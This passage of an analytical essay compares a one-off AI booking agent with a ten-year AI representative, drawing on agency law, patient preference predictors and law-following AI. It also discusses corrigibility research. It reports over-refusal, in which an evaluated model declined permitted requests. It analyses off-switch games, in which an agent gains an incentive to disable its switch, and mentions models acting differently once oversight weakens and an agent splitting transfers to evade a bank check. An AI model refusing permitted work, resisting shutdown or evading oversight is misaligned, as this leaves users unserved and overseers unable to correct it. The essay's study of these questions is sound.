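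An instruction that applies if she develops dementia binds her more tightly, because she may be unable to revoke it. It therefore matters who decides that she has lost capacity. The agent shouldn't decide this itself, because deciding that she has would give it more discretion over her life.

Her instructions may also have gone out of date before she fell ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences, which found that most patients' wishes stay stable but about 30% change unpredictably. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) reports that most people never write a directive, and that existing ones often don't address the situation the patient ends up in. In those cases, somebody has to predict what the patient would have wanted.

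### How well relatives and algorithms predict

Relatives are only moderately good at predicting what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide for a patient without capacity. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogates to guess the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, while random guesses between accepting and refusing treatment would be right half the time.

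A follow-up by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, reported that surrogates patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and that discussing treatment beforehand didn't help either. The second finding is less certain, because *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) describes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates who had discussed or heard the patient's views were more accurate. The median rate of agreement across the research that paper reviews was 71%.

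Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule that summarized American public opinion and used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. On a set of mostly easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and the surrogates, who knew the patients personally, were right 78.4% of the time.

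In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor, which would compare a patient with survey respondents of similar age, religion and so on. Critics objected that treating Ana as people like her wish to be treated doesn't respect her own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a design called the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient to predict her choices. A standing representative would have ten years of such material.

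No one has yet finished a P4 of this kind, but *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model on demographic data, another on data likely to be in medical records and a third on richer personal information. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. Two of the developers had earlier criticised the P4.

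Another test, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), gave GPT-4 some of a synthetic patient's treatment choices and asked it to predict others. It predicted about 70% of them correctly. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. So ten years of data may not make Ana's agent an expert on her. Most of its records will concern bills and trips, and even relevant evidence may stop helping quite early.

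*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers the published objections to the P4. Some critics say language models give different answers when the wording of a question changes. Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that people are also sensitive to wording and that only experiments can show whether models or people do better. Other objections are that a model can't understand a patient's reasons, that social media posts may give a false picture of her, and that the technology could harm relationships between patients and their families.

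The hardest objection is that nobody can check the prediction when it matters. Ana can't confirm it, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her. Earp and colleagues reply that the same is true of her sister's prediction. This is a good defence of using a predictor alongside a relative, but a weaker defence of letting an agent act on its prediction alone, because a widely used model could misjudge thousands of patients in the same way.

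Some of those errors would affect some groups more than others. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system trained on such records may reproduce or widen the difference. A model built on one patient's own data should do better, but only if the patient has left enough of it.

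*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, though they generally thought that the surrogate should determine how to decide. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests and not by what she would have chosen.

Ana could avoid part of the problem by checking the predictions while she still can. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 draft a person's advance directive for her to edit and approve. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study, in which 15 people trained an agent to speak for them about future care. Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, and nine revised a preference over five rounds. Agreement is weaker evidence than a correct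 prediction, because a fluent draft can persuade someone that she has always thought so. Ana's agent could reduce that risk by asking for her own answer before showing its prediction, and by repeating the questions every year. If she later lost capacity, whoever decided for her would know which of her wishes had lasted and which had changed.

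## When may each kind of agent refuse?

Even when Ana's wishes are clear and up to date, her agent may have grounds for not carrying them out. The word "refusal" covers four acts:

1. declining the appointment before it begins;
2. declining one instruction and carrying on with everything else;
3. objecting to an instruction and then following it;
4. withdrawing from the appointment altogether.

A task delegate usually needs only the option to decline. Ana's hotel task consists of a single instruction, so if the agent declines it, there is nothing left to continue or withdraw from. If she asks it to book under a false name, it declines, and she is no worse off than before she asked. The agent can raise any objection, such as that guests complain about mice, before it accepts the job.

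This fails when a problem arises halfway through the task. Suppose the task is to book the whole Lisbon trip, and the agent has already bought nonrefundable flights when Ana tells it to lie about her age to get a pensioner's discount on the room. If the agent stops there, she has flights but no room. It should refuse to lie, then book a room at full price.

The ten-year agent needs all four acts. Before starting, it might turn down the medical part of the job because it can't read the clinic's records reliably. In year three, it might refuse to tell Ana's insurer that a laptop she dropped was stolen, but still pay her electricity bill that afternoon. If it could only accept everything or leave, it would have to choose between helping with a false claim and abandoning her bills. When she wants to send her mother a curt letter, it can warn her that the letter will hurt and then send it. It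 might withdraw if she kept making false claims, because its ordinary work on her letters and payments would then help her commit fraud.

### Four grounds for refusing

An agent's reasons for refusing differ in whether Ana could remove the objection herself.

| Ground | Example | Could Ana remove the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| **Illegality** | She tells the agent to report the broken laptop as stolen | No |
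| **Harm to others** | She tells it to inform a neighbour's employer about his drinking | No, because the neighbour would bear the harm |
| **Lack of authority** | Her brother emails the agent and asks it to send him 2,000 euros | Yes, by approving the payment |
| **Harm to Ana** | She tells it to put all her savings into one risky share | Disputed |

Illegality and harm to others often go together, as in the false claim, but not always. Renting out a spare room for one weekend without registering it with the city may be illegal but harm nobody. The message to the neighbour's employer may be legal even though it could get him fired.

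Lack of authority is the mildest ground for refusal because it needn't involve any disagreement. An instruction from Ana normally authorizes the agent to act. The problem arises when somebody else gives the instruction, or when Ana wants something she has no right to grant, such as access to her brother's bank account. If her brother asks the agent for money, it should hold the payment and ask Ana.

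### Ana's savings

Suppose Ana has 60,000 euros in savings and tells an agent to put all of it into shares in one small mining company. The instruction is lawful and the money is hers, so the agent's only reason to refuse is that she may lose it.

She might give this instruction to a stranger's agent, such as one a brokerage offers to anyone who opens an account. That agent doesn't know whether 60,000 euros is everything she has or a tenth of it, or whether she has followed the company for years. It can warn her that a single company's shares may lose most of their value, ask her to confirm the amount, and place the order. If it refused, it would be assuming that she was making a mistake, when its only evidence is that most people would be.

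Her agent of ten years knows much more. The money would cover eighteen months of her spending, she has no other savings, and her roof needs repairs in March. The agent may also have seen that she first heard of the company yesterday, in a message from someone she has never met.

These facts clearly justify a stronger objection and give some support to refusing. The loss would be large and hard to reverse. Ana appointed the agent partly to keep her money safe when she wasn't paying attention, and with ten years of records it can judge better than a stranger could whether she will regret this.

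The argument against refusing is that adults are entitled to take risks with their own money. Refusing is the most forceful form of the trustee model, since it overrides a decision Ana has actually made. The agent could also be wrong, or biased if its provider earns fees on her savings account and so gains when the agent declines to empty it. And a refusal is harder to get around after ten years. If the brokerage's agent declines, Ana can open an account elsewhere the same day. If her own agent declines, she may not remember which bank holds the money or how to log in. Her dependence on the agent therefore weakens its right to block her, even though its knowledge gives it more reason to object.

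The message from a stranger complicates this. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone may hold back a person who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Where the danger is only a possibility, Mill would warn him and let him choose. An honest but risky share poses that kind of danger, and OpenAI's approach of warning users and then deferring to them would lead to the same result. A fraudulent share is more like the unsafe bridge, because Ana wants to invest her savings, not give them to a thief. The agent can reasonably hold the order while it shows her the evidence.

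But victims of fraud often don't believe the evidence. If Ana reads it and still insists, the agent could decline to place the order but tell her where the money is and how to move it. That would keep the agent out of the fraud and leave the decision with her, though it would do little to protect her.

### What lawyers may refuse

Agency law has long required human agents to obey a principal's instructions only when those instructions are lawful. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a promise to do something unlawful isn't enforceable, and that an agent who breaks the law on a principal's orders is still personally liable. A human assistant could therefore refuse to file Ana's false claim without breaching any duty to her, and could face prosecution if he filed it.

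Lawyers have more detailed rules in the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which American states have adopted with variations. Under rule 1.2, the client decides the objectives, such as whether to settle a case, and the lawyer consults the client about the means. A lawyer who thinks a settlement is foolishly low must still accept it if the client decides to. The same rule forbids lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, although they may explain its legal consequences. So a lawyer could tell Ana what happens to people who defraud insurers, but couldn't write the claim for her.

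Under Rule 1.16, lawyers must withdraw if continuing would mean breaking the law or the professional rules. They may also withdraw for weaker reasons, such as when the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, or when leaving would not materially harm the client. In a court case they may need the judge's permission, and they must stay if the judge orders it. A lawyer who leaves must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, allowing time to find another lawyer, and returning papers and unearned fees.

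A lawyer who has a good reason to leave is therefore still responsible for how the client fares afterwards. Under the same rule, an agent that declines a hotel booking before starting it has little left to do. The ten-year agent has much more to do, and can't quit on Wednesday over an insurance claim if Ana has a prescription due on Thursday and nobody else knows about it.

A comment on rule 1.3 also distinguishes between short and long service. A lawyer hired for one matter is finished when that matter is resolved. But a client whom a lawyer has long served on various matters may sometimes assume that the service will continue until the lawyer gives notice. By the same reasoning, the hotel agent can turn down Ana's next trip by not taking it on, but the ten-year agent has to tell her before it stops opening her letters.

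The rule on repugnance is harder to apply to AI. It protects the lawyer's conscience, and clients can usually find another lawyer with different views. But every copy of a widely used model is likely to decline the same lawful request.

### Law-following AI

The rules for human agents rely partly on fear of punishment, but a program can't be sent to prison for filing a false claim. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about what they call "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when breaking it wouldn't benefit their principals. If Ana's agent were a henchman, it would file the false claim unless the insurer was likely to check. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that, by default, there may be a market for such agents.

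They propose that, at least where the stakes are high, the law should require developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally, even if the principal orders it or would gain from it. The law would also impose duties on the agents themselves, without making them legal persons. The proposal is based partly on how the law treats companies, which are also artificial actors. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their own duties. Legislators thus try to make companies law-abiding from the start, as well as punishing them afterwards.

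O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They don't insist that agents obey every law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because officials' legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent, and they are unsure how far it extends elsewhere. They are therefore less confident about Ana's household agent. They would readily say it should refuse to commit insurance fraud, but they leave open whether it should also refuse to advertise her unregistered spare room.

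An agent also needs some way to tell what is illegal, such as predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the prediction must not rely on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, which could change the verdict without making the act legal. But some rules rarely come before a court, so the agent would have little to predict in those cases.

More than forty scholars discussed the idea in Cambridge in August 2025, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report several objections in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. One is that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of, and that legislators may have written some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them every time. This is a bigger problem for a standing representative. A hotel agent handles one transaction, but an agent that handles all of Ana's letters and money would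 come across every small breach of the law over ten years, such as not declaring her cleaner's wages, and could refuse to help with any of them. It might also refuse unevenly. In one of the workshop's examples, a model learns that men commit more violent crime and so refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

Some participants thought ordinary liability could prevent many of the wrongs agents commit, since companies that have to pay for those wrongs have a reason to prevent them. Others doubted this because insurers will bear much of the cost, and insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Another worry was that duties on software would draw attention away from its developers. Since Ana can't recover money from a program, a duty on the agent would have to add to the provider's duties, not replace them.

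Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent faces a problem whether it follows the letter or the spirit of the law. If it follows the letter, it may find a technically legal way to cause the harm a law was meant to prevent. If it follows the spirit, it has to work out what each law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. This is partly right, but people disagree much less about the purpose of a law against insurance fraud than about how to live. An agent that follows the spirit of the law therefore still has fewer moral questions to settle than one that follows good values in general.

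Hernandez Delgado also argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to expect law-following to be easier to build into a model than good values. Models can behave well during tests and differently once oversight weakens, so an agent might pass every test of law-following and still file the false claim. Any refusal rule that a provider tries to train into a model has the same problem, so the problem is no reason to prefer a different rule. It is a reason to keep monitoring agents after release, as Hernandez Delgado recommends.

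Laws written for people may also fit AI agents badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a program, and that acts which are harmless when people do them may be harmful when AI systems do them much faster and at far greater scale. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that nobody has to decide what an agent intended if it never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property. This approach works for the insurance claim, but it works less well when the act is ordinary and only the purpose makes it wrong, as when someone moves money between accounts to hide it from a creditor.

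### Refusals that nothing required

An agent with good grounds for refusing also has to recognise when those grounds don't apply. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests this for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in April 2026 and found that they generally don't accept an agent's duties towards users. The tests therefore use a model contract that sets out such duties, including loyalty, care, obedience and a duty to act. A second file records the user's authorisation, which limits purchases to $200 each, approves sellers such as Apple and Amazon, and rules out automatically renewing subscriptions.

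Greenwood gave these terms to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had it answer 47 requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Rule-based programs checked each answer for specific conduct. A larger model, GPT-4o, then compared the answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do.

| Check | Requests it applied to | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a chance to confirm or correct a transaction | 47 | 47 |
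| Kept sellers' commissions from influencing its advice | 3 | 3 |
| Respected restrictions in a website's machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| Put a legal requirement before company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Negotiated properly with another fiduciary | 1 | 1 |
| Overall judgement, consumer requests | 40 | 33 (82.5%) |
| Overall judgement, business requests | 7 | 7 (100%) |

Greenwood classes all seven overall failures as over-refusal, meaning the model declined something it had authority to do. One user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth. The model replied that this was outside its authorisation because it could only carry out transactions with specific vendors. It gave the same reason for declining to recommend a restaurant to a hungry user. Neither request involved a purchase, so neither needed those permissions. The model treated the file's limits on what it could buy as a complete list of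 what it could do.

A human assistant who may spend up to $200 at two shops would be unlikely to conclude that he can't look up the price of a car. Greenwood explains the failures as a conflict between the duty to act and the duty to stay within the user's limits. Because its instructions contained so much cautionary language, the model tended to refuse when it was unclear whether a request was allowed. Greenwood recommends that developers spell out the duty to act and give examples of requests that are clearly allowed.

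Some of the scores are less informative than they look. In one of the seven failures, a user asked for a credit report on a man called John Doe to give to a bank, and the model declined on privacy grounds. Greenwood's expected answer was to produce the report with care, but declining seems reasonable if nothing shows that John Doe agreed. The perfect score for confirmation includes requests that the model refused. The model passed that check on the Honda question because there was no transaction to confirm, so an agent that refused everything would presumably pass too. The difference between consumer and business requests may also be due to chance, since a model with an 82.5% chance of passing each request would pass all seven business requests about 26% of the time.

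Greenwood acknowledges that the scenarios were designed to test particular duties and aren't a sample of what people really ask. A language model did the grading, and nobody has measured how much its grades vary between runs. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-4o mini, so its failure rate is weak evidence about the agents now on sale. The way it failed is still a useful warning to anyone who writes an agent's permissions as a list.

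The biggest limitation for a standing representative is that the tests don't cover long interactions, where over-refusal could be harder to notice. When the model declines to recommend a restaurant, the user knows and can look elsewhere. But if Ana's ten-year agent wrongly concludes that it has no authority to compare insurance policies, it never compares them, and she doesn't find out.

### Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules

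*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of excessive caution are as real as those of causing harm. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. It should also give weight to the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Under this guidance, Claude should probably object firmly to Ana's instruction about her savings and then follow it, though Anthropic leaves Claude to judge how to weigh these considerations.

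Claude may also decline. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic asking it to act as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". It can decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping. It mustn't deliberately do worse work while implying it's doing its best. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* says Claude can refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic.

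Askell and colleagues limit this freedom to object by saying that Claude shouldn't undermine people who have a legitimate role in overseeing it, for example when they tell it to stop. Such an objector may decline to take part but may not sabotage what others do. In the savings example, an agent would be allowed to decline to buy the shares, but not to change Ana's password to stop her from buying them herself.

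Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027, and that its aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

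Human control can also be at stake in small matters. Suppose Ana's bank phones customers to check any transfer above 5,000 euros. An agent could avoid the call by moving her 60,000 euros in twelve transfers of 5,000. An agent that kept people in control would instead tell her that it can't complete the transfer without the call. Anthropic's passage on conscientious objection covers a different case, where the model could complete a task but judges that it shouldn't.

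Neither Anthropic's passage nor Microsoft's stated aim distinguishes a single task from a continuing relationship. Anthropic's passage applies within a conversation, no matter how long the agent has served. Anthropic does ask Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing, but an agent can do that even in a single exchange. Both approaches suit the hotel booking almost unchanged. If the agent declines without explanation or fails to book a room, Ana knows she has no room and can look for one herself.

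The ten-year agent needs more than this. If it declines to renew Ana's home insurance and doesn't explain why, she can't correct the problem. A human agent would normally have to tell her. Failing a task is also safe only if somebody finds out in time. If the pharmacy's website rejects the order for Thursday's prescription, the agent shouldn't bypass the site's checks, but it should tell Ana on Tuesday and look for a permitted alternative, such as asking the clinic to phone the pharmacy.

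## How does each appointment end?

Ana's hotel agent has authority over one booking, so its authority ends once it has booked the room, and nobody needs to dismiss it. A power of attorney can end in the same way. Under Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), it terminates when "the purpose of the power of attorney is accomplished", for example when the agent has sold the one house the power covered.

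The ten-year agent never finishes its job, because another letter always arrives. It has to give notice before it stops, like a lawyer whose long-standing client assumes he will carry on. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.3 Diligence*, the state's rule for lawyers with comments, adds that the lawyer should clear up any doubt about whether the relationship still exists, preferably in writing, because the client may otherwise think somebody is looking after her affairs when nobody is. This norm applies mainly to continuing service, since a courier who has delivered a parcel rarely needs to send such a letter.

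A single job can also leave duties after it ends. In the comment's example, a lawyer has lost a client's case and they haven't agreed whether he will handle an appeal. He must discuss the possibility of appealing before he drops the matter. If the Lisbon hotel cancels Ana's reservation a week later and writes to the travel agent, he should pass the message on, even though he no longer has authority to book another room. A hotel agent that has shut down can't forward the message, so it should give the hotel Ana's own address when it books.

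### Death, dismissal and changed circumstances

The American Law Institute's Restatement lists the ways an agent's actual authority can end. Suppose again that both of Ana's agents are people.

| What ends the authority | Travel agent who books one hotel | Assistant for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (section 3.09) | He completes the booking | The ten years run out, or both agree to stop sooner |
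| Changed circumstances (3.09) | He learns that the conference Ana was travelling for is off | He learns that her brother, whose phone bill he pays until the brother finds work, has a job |
| Revocation (3.10) | She calls him off before he books | She dismisses him in year three |
| Renunciation (3.10) | He tells her he is too busy | He resigns |
| Death of either person (3.07) | Unlikely during one afternoon | Likely enough to need a plan |
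| Ana's loss of capacity (3.08) | Unlikely during one afternoon | His authority ends unless a written document keeps it in force |

A statute can also end an agent's authority in other circumstances.

Changed circumstances are the hardest for an agent to handle because they can end his authority without Ana saying anything. His authority ends when he should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree to what he is doing. An assistant who reads her post will see that the conference is off, but the travel agent may not. An AI agent that pays the brother's phone bill every month may keep paying after it receives the email about his new job, unless it periodically checks whether the reason for each schedule still holds.

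Under section 3.10, Ana can dismiss her assistant in year three even if their contract promises him ten years. He might be able to claim compensation, but he can't keep his authority. He can also resign despite the contract. In both cases, his authority ends when the other person has notice of the decision.

Notice is less straightforward with software. A human assistant in the OpenClaw incident would have lost his authority to touch the inbox when he read Summer Yue's first message telling him to stop. A program may receive such a message in its chat window while another part of it keeps working, so a user who wants to end its authority must be able to cut off its access as well as tell it to stop.

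Under the Restatement's more cautious rule for loss of capacity, the assistant's authority ends only when he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found Ana to lack capacity. If she is under anaesthetic when her brother asks for his loan, the assistant keeps whatever authority he had before the anaesthetic.

### Authority that outlasts a dismissal

Suppose Ana dismisses her assistant on Monday. On Wednesday he orders 900 euros of repairs from a plumber who has taken his orders for six years and hasn't heard about the dismissal. The assistant no longer has actual authority, but under section 3.11 his apparent authority lasts until the plumber can no longer reasonably believe that the assistant acts for Ana. The plumber can therefore probably hold Ana to the order.

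The travel agent dealt with one hotel about one room, so few people could make this mistake about him. After ten years, the assistant has dealt with a landlord, a clinic, a bank and dozens of shops. Each has good reason to keep trusting him, and Ana may not remember them all.

Riedl and Desai point out that computer science has paid little attention to outsiders like the plumber, because its usual model of an agent includes only the agent and its user. Yet a working password has much the same effect as apparent authority. If a dismissed AI agent can still log in to Ana's bank, the bank sees a customer with the right credentials and has no reason to question a payment. Whether or not courts apply the doctrine of apparent authority to a program, Ana would have to dispute the payment.

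A dismissed agent's access can stay in use even if the agent isn't rebellious. A schedule it set up in its second year may still run every month, or another program may have a copy of its login. Credentials that expire at the end of each task would prevent much of this. The draft bill from Senator Warner's office would also require a way to tell large platforms promptly that a user has revoked an agent's access.

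Appointing a new agent doesn't necessarily remove the old one either. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a new power of attorney leaves an earlier one in force unless the new one expressly revokes it. The rule is meant to let people appoint a second agent for a small task, such as signing the papers for an out-of-town property, without accidentally dismissing the first. Someone who installs a new AI agent in year six could likewise have two agents with access to her bank account, and might think she has only one.

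### Durable powers of attorney

A durable power of attorney remains in force if the principal loses capacity. The uniform act makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise, which reverses the rule in the act it replaced. Its drafters assumed most people would rather keep the agent they chose than have a court appoint a guardian. If a court appoints a guardian anyway, the agent keeps his authority until the court limits or ends it, but is then accountable to the guardian as well as the principal.

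This would cover only part of Ana's ten-year appointment, because the act excludes health-care decisions. She would need a separate document for those, and the person with the financial power would have to cooperate with whoever made her medical decisions. An AI agent that had handled both for seven years might then have to answer to two people, who could disagree about whether to spend her savings on a private nurse.

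Since software can't accept an appointment, Ana could appoint her sister, who could keep using the AI agent to pay bills and answer letters. The sister would give the instructions and could dismiss the agent if it performed badly. This protects Ana better than an agent that keeps running with nobody to stop it, provided the sister has time to check its work.

Ana would also have to choose when the power begins. It takes effect at once unless the document names a later date or event, such as her incapacity. The act's commentary cites a survey of lawyers in which 61% said their clients preferred an immediate power and 23% said their clients preferred a later start. The commentary argues that anyone Ana can trust with the power later should be trustworthy enough to have it now. That argument is reasonable for a sister but less convincing for an AI agent, since its provider may replace the model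 several times before Ana falls ill.

If the power depends on Ana's incapacity, she may name someone to decide whether she is incapacitated. The commentary would even allow her to name the agent, though she shouldn't if the agent is an AI. If she names nobody, a physician or a licensed psychologist can decide.

Even a durable power ends when the principal dies. If the sister pays an electricity bill the next morning in good faith, before hearing the news, the payment still binds Ana's estate. A relative will usually hear within a day or so, but an AI agent might not find out for months, particularly if Ana lived alone and rarely replied to it. It could go on renewing her subscriptions and sending birthday messages in her name. Ana could tell it beforehand to contact her sister whenever Ana has been silent for five days, and to stop everything except essential payments if nobody answers.

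Some appointments end without anyone dismissing the agent. Unless the document says otherwise, a spouse serving as agent loses authority when either partner files for divorce, because the two may then have opposing interests. Ana could write a similar condition for her AI agent, such as losing access to her insurance papers if her insurer buys the AI's provider.

### The off-switch game

These rules assume that the agent will obey them or that a court can punish disobedience. A program that pursues a goal may have a reason to resist dismissal, because it can't achieve the goal after someone switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee.

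Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose Ana's agent could manage her affairs for another month. Let U be what that month would be worth to her, compared with switching the agent off now. U may be negative, and the agent doesn't know it for certain. The game then has two steps:

1. The agent can carry on and disable its off switch, which gives Ana U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait.
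2. If it waits, Ana either lets it carry on, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

The agent wants the best result for Ana. If it decides alone, it can get her the larger of E[U], the expected value of U, and 0. If it waits and she always decides correctly, it will carry on only when U is positive. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that another month is worth 50 euros to Ana and a 40% chance that it would cost her 30. If it carries on without asking, the expected value is 30 − 12 = 18 euros. If it waits, she stops it in the bad case, and the expected value rises by 12 euros to 30.

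Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative if the person decides rationally, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. The agent has a reason to accept being switched off because it learns something from Ana's decision. It would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, which could also switch it off but is no more likely to strike when U is negative.

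### Confidence, mistakes and private knowledge

The agent gains less from waiting as it becomes more confident about U. Suppose its belief about U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 euros. If the standard deviation is 200 euros, the gain from waiting is about 40 euros. If the standard deviation is 50 euros, the gain is about 42 cents. The larger gain might describe an agent in its first month with Ana, and the smaller one an agent that has known her for eight years.

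So far Ana has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that she chooses wrongly a fixed share of the time, whatever is at stake. With the standard deviation at 2, waiting is still worthwhile as long as she is wrong less than about 22% of the time. At 0.5, she would have to be wrong less than about 0.4% of the time, or one decision in 240, and hardly anyone is that reliable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the milder assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the agent's confidence has the same effect. They also prove that an agent completely certain of U should wait only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for an agent that learns a person's preferences from signals she sends. If she is not fully rational, the agent will disable its switch unless it is uncertain. Milli and colleagues'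 robots became less obedient with experience for much the same reason.

Dependence weakens the incentive further. Suppose that by year eight Ana has no idea how to pay her own bills, so switching the agent off abruptly would cost her an extra 300 euros in late fees. The expected value of another month rises from 100 euros to 400. Even if the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start, with a standard deviation of 200 euros, the gain from waiting falls from 40 euros to about 1.70. If someone else were ready to take over the bills, Ana would avoid those fees, and the agent would have much less reason to keep going.

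*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a person and her AI assistant each know something the other doesn't. In one example, the person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code is for. Each combination is equally likely.

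| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

Doing nothing scores 0. If the assistant always asks, the best she can do is approve the code when she has the new system, which scores 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average score is 1.75. So the assistant sometimes does better by not asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

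If an assistant can tell the person it works for everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without making her worse off. But Garber and colleagues show that when it can tell her only part of what it has observed, the best strategy can involve deferring to her less than if it could tell her nothing. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can also reduce how much the assistant should defer. An agent booking a hotel can tell Ana all it knows about two rooms, but an agent that has read ten years of her post can only give her a summary.

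Garber and colleagues assume a single decision and no burden on the person's attention, and current agents don't calculate Δ before they respond to a stop button. The off-switch game therefore doesn't show how a dot or Muse will behave when its user dismisses it. It is still a reason not to rely on uncertainty alone, because a good standing representative is supposed to get to know its principal.

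### A duty to stop

Under agency law, Ana's human assistant loses his authority when she dismisses him, however sure he is that she is making a mistake, and even if he is right. He can tell her he disagrees, but he can't keep opening her post while he tries to persuade her.

Some AI researchers want to build a similar duty into machines. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's framework, which ranks an agent's goals in strict order, so success on a lower goal can't make up for failing a higher one. Nayebi proves that the framework meets formal criteria for corrigibility, meaning that the agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The framework doesn't require the agent to be unsure what people want. If accepting shutdown ranks above being useful, the agent stops however confident it has become. Anthropic's rule that Claude shouldn't undermine its legitimate overseers has a similar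 purpose.

A strict duty will sometimes give the wrong result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. With advanced dementia, Ana might similarly tell her agent to stop because a reminder startled her, and then miss her medicine.

But an exception for confused people would require the agent to judge whether Ana is confused, and an overconfident agent could use it to ignore her when she is lucid. It would be safer to let somebody else hold the switch once a doctor has found that she lacks capacity. Until then, the agent should stop when she says so. If she didn't mean it, she can usually restart the agent that afternoon, but she may be unable to undo what it does after she has tried to stop it.

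An immediate stop can also leave work half done. The hotel agent can just stop searching, but the ten-year agent may have sold Ana's car that morning and not yet cancelled the insurance. She might want it to finish that. She should agree in advance to a short list of things it may finish, because otherwise an agent could always find more work to finish. For everything else, it can leave her a note of what is outstanding.

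### When the provider ends the relationship

Ana may want to keep an agent that its provider changes or withdraws. Lange argues that the provider has a duty to be candid from the start. An assistant that seems constant and committed is misleading if the company has made no such promise and may discontinue it. On this view, a provider that invites Ana to hand over her affairs for ten years shouldn't reserve the right to close the service at a month's notice, or should at least tell her so before she begins.

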